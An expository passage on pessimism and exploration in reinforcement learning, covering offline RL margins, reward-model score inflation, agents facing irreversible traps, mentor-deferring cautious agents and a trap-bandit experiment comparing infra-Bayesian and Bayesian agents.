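Optimistic and pessimistic agents can act differently on the same confidence interval. After 100 pulls with an average reward of 0.55, an optimistic agent like UCB values the uncertain arm near the top of its interval, 0.65, and pulls it. A maxmin agent values it at 0.45 and does not. If the optimistic agent has overrated the arm, further pulls soon correct the estimate. A maxmin agent that has underrated the arm doesn't collect the data that would reveal its mistake. Optimism is therefore the better rule for an agent that can keep collecting data and can survive its mistakes.

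An offline agent has only its records, so it cannot correct an overestimate. Jin, Yang and Wang analyse this problem in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). To illustrate their argument, suppose a hospital has records of 101 treatments. One treatment works 60% of the time, and doctors have used it 1,000 times. The other 100 work 40% of the time, and doctors have used each five times. At least one of these rare treatments will almost certainly have worked in at least four of its five uses, so an agent that picks the treatment with the highest average will pick one that works only 40% of the time.

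Each average is unbiased on its own. The error arises because the agent picks a treatment whose average was too high by chance. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation, and they correct for it by subtracting a margin $\Gamma(a)$ from the estimate $\hat\mu(a)$ for each action $a$. The margins must be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within its margin of the true mean $\mu(a)$. An exploring agent would add the same kind of margin as a bonus.

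For 95% confidence in all 101 estimates at once, a standard bound gives a margin of 0.06 for the common treatment and 0.91 for each rare one. The common treatment then scores about 0.54 and the rare ones at most 0.09. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest score and $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

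The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score, and the outer steps hold because every estimate is within its margin. The agent loses at most twice the margin of the best action, which is about 0.13 here. Adding more bad treatments with few records hardly changes this bound.

In a decision process, the agent works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin at each step. Its loss is then at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the optimal policy would take. Jin and colleagues also study processes whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. If $K$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps cover the optimal policy well, the loss is of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no other method can improve on this with the same data by more than factors that depend on $d$ and $H$.

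This guarantee is of no use if the best treatment is one of those with five records. An alternative is to average over the possible success rates, but the result depends on the prior. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on every success rate would estimate 0.86 for a treatment that worked five times out of five, and would make the same mistake as the naive agent. A Bayesian who noticed that the rare treatments together succeeded 40% of the time could avoid the mistake by choosing a prior centred on that rate.

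Language models can run into the same problem when they learn from a reward model trained on a fixed set of human choices. Suppose a language model writes sixteen equally good responses, and the reward model's scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest score is then too high by about 1.8 on average. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm could collect new choices where its ensemble disagreed. With a fixed set of choices, designers following the pessimism principle would instead subtract a margin for the disagreement from the score. This helps only if the disagreement reflects the true error.

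Jin and colleagues assume that the records come from the environment in which the agent will act. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study an agent whose records come from a similar but different environment. For example, a shop might use sales of old products to plan for a new one. The agent can also collect new data. It keeps one estimate based only on the new data and another based on all the data, and uses whichever is more reliable.

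In the two-arm example, suppose the agent has 10,000 old records of an arm whose $p$ differs from the present one by at most 0.05. The old records give a margin of about 0.06, with 0.05 for the possible difference in $p$ and 0.01 for chance. New data alone reach that margin after about 260 pulls, so the old records help most before then.

Zhang and Sinclair prove that the agent's regret over $K$ new episodes is at most of order $dH^2\sqrt K$, the same order as without the records. Regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ if the records are plentiful and varied enough and the two environments are close. Their analysis and simulations suggest that in this setting the agent should use old records to estimate as precisely as it can, without enforcing pessimism, since the best policy for the old environment may be bad for the new one. However, the agent needs an upper limit on how much the environments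 differ, which the designer still has to choose.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Collecting more data does not help an agent that has fallen into a trap. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules traps out by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and study agents that explore enough to succeed in every environment a computer could simulate.

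An agent succeeds here if the value of its policy approaches the best value it could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck where no action yields any reward counts as optimal. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets it eventually causes every event it remains able to cause, including its own destruction.

An agent that is optimal in every environment has to keep jumping off a roof if it keeps getting the chance. Suppose it stopped for good after three jumps. Another environment could be identical until the fourth jump and then pay the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would also stop after three jumps there and never get that reward. If each jump has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 jumps is below 1%. It can avoid eventual destruction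 only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

The proof assumes that the real environment does not already offer near-maximal reward forever, and that the agent does not rule out any computable environment. An agent with a narrower model class need not try dangerous actions to learn what they do, but its safety then depends on how accurate the class is.

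A Bayesian agent can start exploring and later stop. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that action 1 will never give a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a large reward, but it avoids the fate of the agent that keeps jumping.

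### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. Their agent, Mentee, lets the mentor choose the action more often when Mentee expects to learn more from the result. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents designed to be optimal everywhere.

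When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises average reward under its posterior, so it may try something new and dangerous that looks good on average. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses the maxmin rule with its set of most probable models. At each step it does the following:

1. It finds the policy with the best worst case over this set, and notes that policy's worst-case value.
2. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world.
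3. If the mentor's value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.
4. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less. It is also unlikely to be the first to cause any event $E$ that has never happened, even if nobody told it to avoid $E$. The proof uses a copy of the true environment $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and pays nothing afterwards. Until then, the data fit the copy as well as the truth, so the copy's weight remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the truth's weight. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent's set includes the copy, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or defers. If $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true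 environment, this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

This formula shows how extreme the pessimism may have to be. If $c_E$ is 0.01 and $w(\mu)$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999995$. If the mentor acts alone until the truth has half of the posterior weight, $\beta=0.99975$ is enough. A designer knows neither $c_E$ nor $w(\mu)$, so they can use the formula to understand what $\beta$ does but not to choose its value.

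Any model class with this property makes the agent as wary of good novelties, such as the first cure for a disease, as it is of bad ones. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one. The theorem does not cover events that the mentor has already caused, so the mentor has to be safe, but it need not be able to recognise danger. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may never carry out some complicated and disastrous plan, yet fail to recognise it when an agent begins it.

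The agent's model class has to contain the true environment. For a rich world, that class would be so large that no computer could run the agent exactly. The performance results cover only the long run. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

### The trap-bandit experiment

In a small experiment, Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. They do not state this chance or the number of rounds, but their results fit a chance of 1% and runs of 100 rounds. On those figures, a pull of the 0.7 arm gives on average 9.6 less reward than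 a pull of the other arm in a risky world, and 0.4 more in a safe world.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward, but assumes the worst case about whether the world is safe or risky. The two Bayesian agents instead assign a prior probability to the world being risky. One is greedy and picks the arm with the highest expected reward, while the other uses Thompson sampling. Regret is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

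| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
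| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need to know how common risky worlds are, and it avoids the heavy losses of a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong. But a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The experiment therefore shows that a confident false prior is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that averaging itself causes the losses.

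The prior also has to be very wrong to cause this much harm. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% per pull, a greedy Bayesian prefers the lower-reward arm whenever it thinks the chance that the world is risky is above 4%. A prior of 10% would be far below the true 99% but would lead to much the same cautious behaviour.

Caution adds about 39 units of regret in a safe world and prevents about 600 in a risky one. If we treat these medians as rough averages, caution lowers average regret when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer who can't give a precise probability may still know whether it is above or below 6%. A designer who knows nothing about the risk might accept a certain loss of 39 to avoid a possible loss of 600, but the experiment cannot show whether that is a good trade.

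The researchers also included the risky worlds, and therefore the trap, in the cautious agent's hypotheses. It too would have fallen into a trap that they hadn't included. Because the agent survives each catastrophe and goes on playing, this problem is milder than the traps that Cohen and colleagues study.

In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent almost never pulls the better arm, so it does not learn that the arm is harmless. An agent that initially considered the safe and risky worlds equally likely would need about 316 pulls without a catastrophe to lower its probability of a risky world to 4%. But in a risky world, it would have a 96% chance of a catastrophe within that many pulls. Records of other people's pulls would give it the same evidence without the risk.
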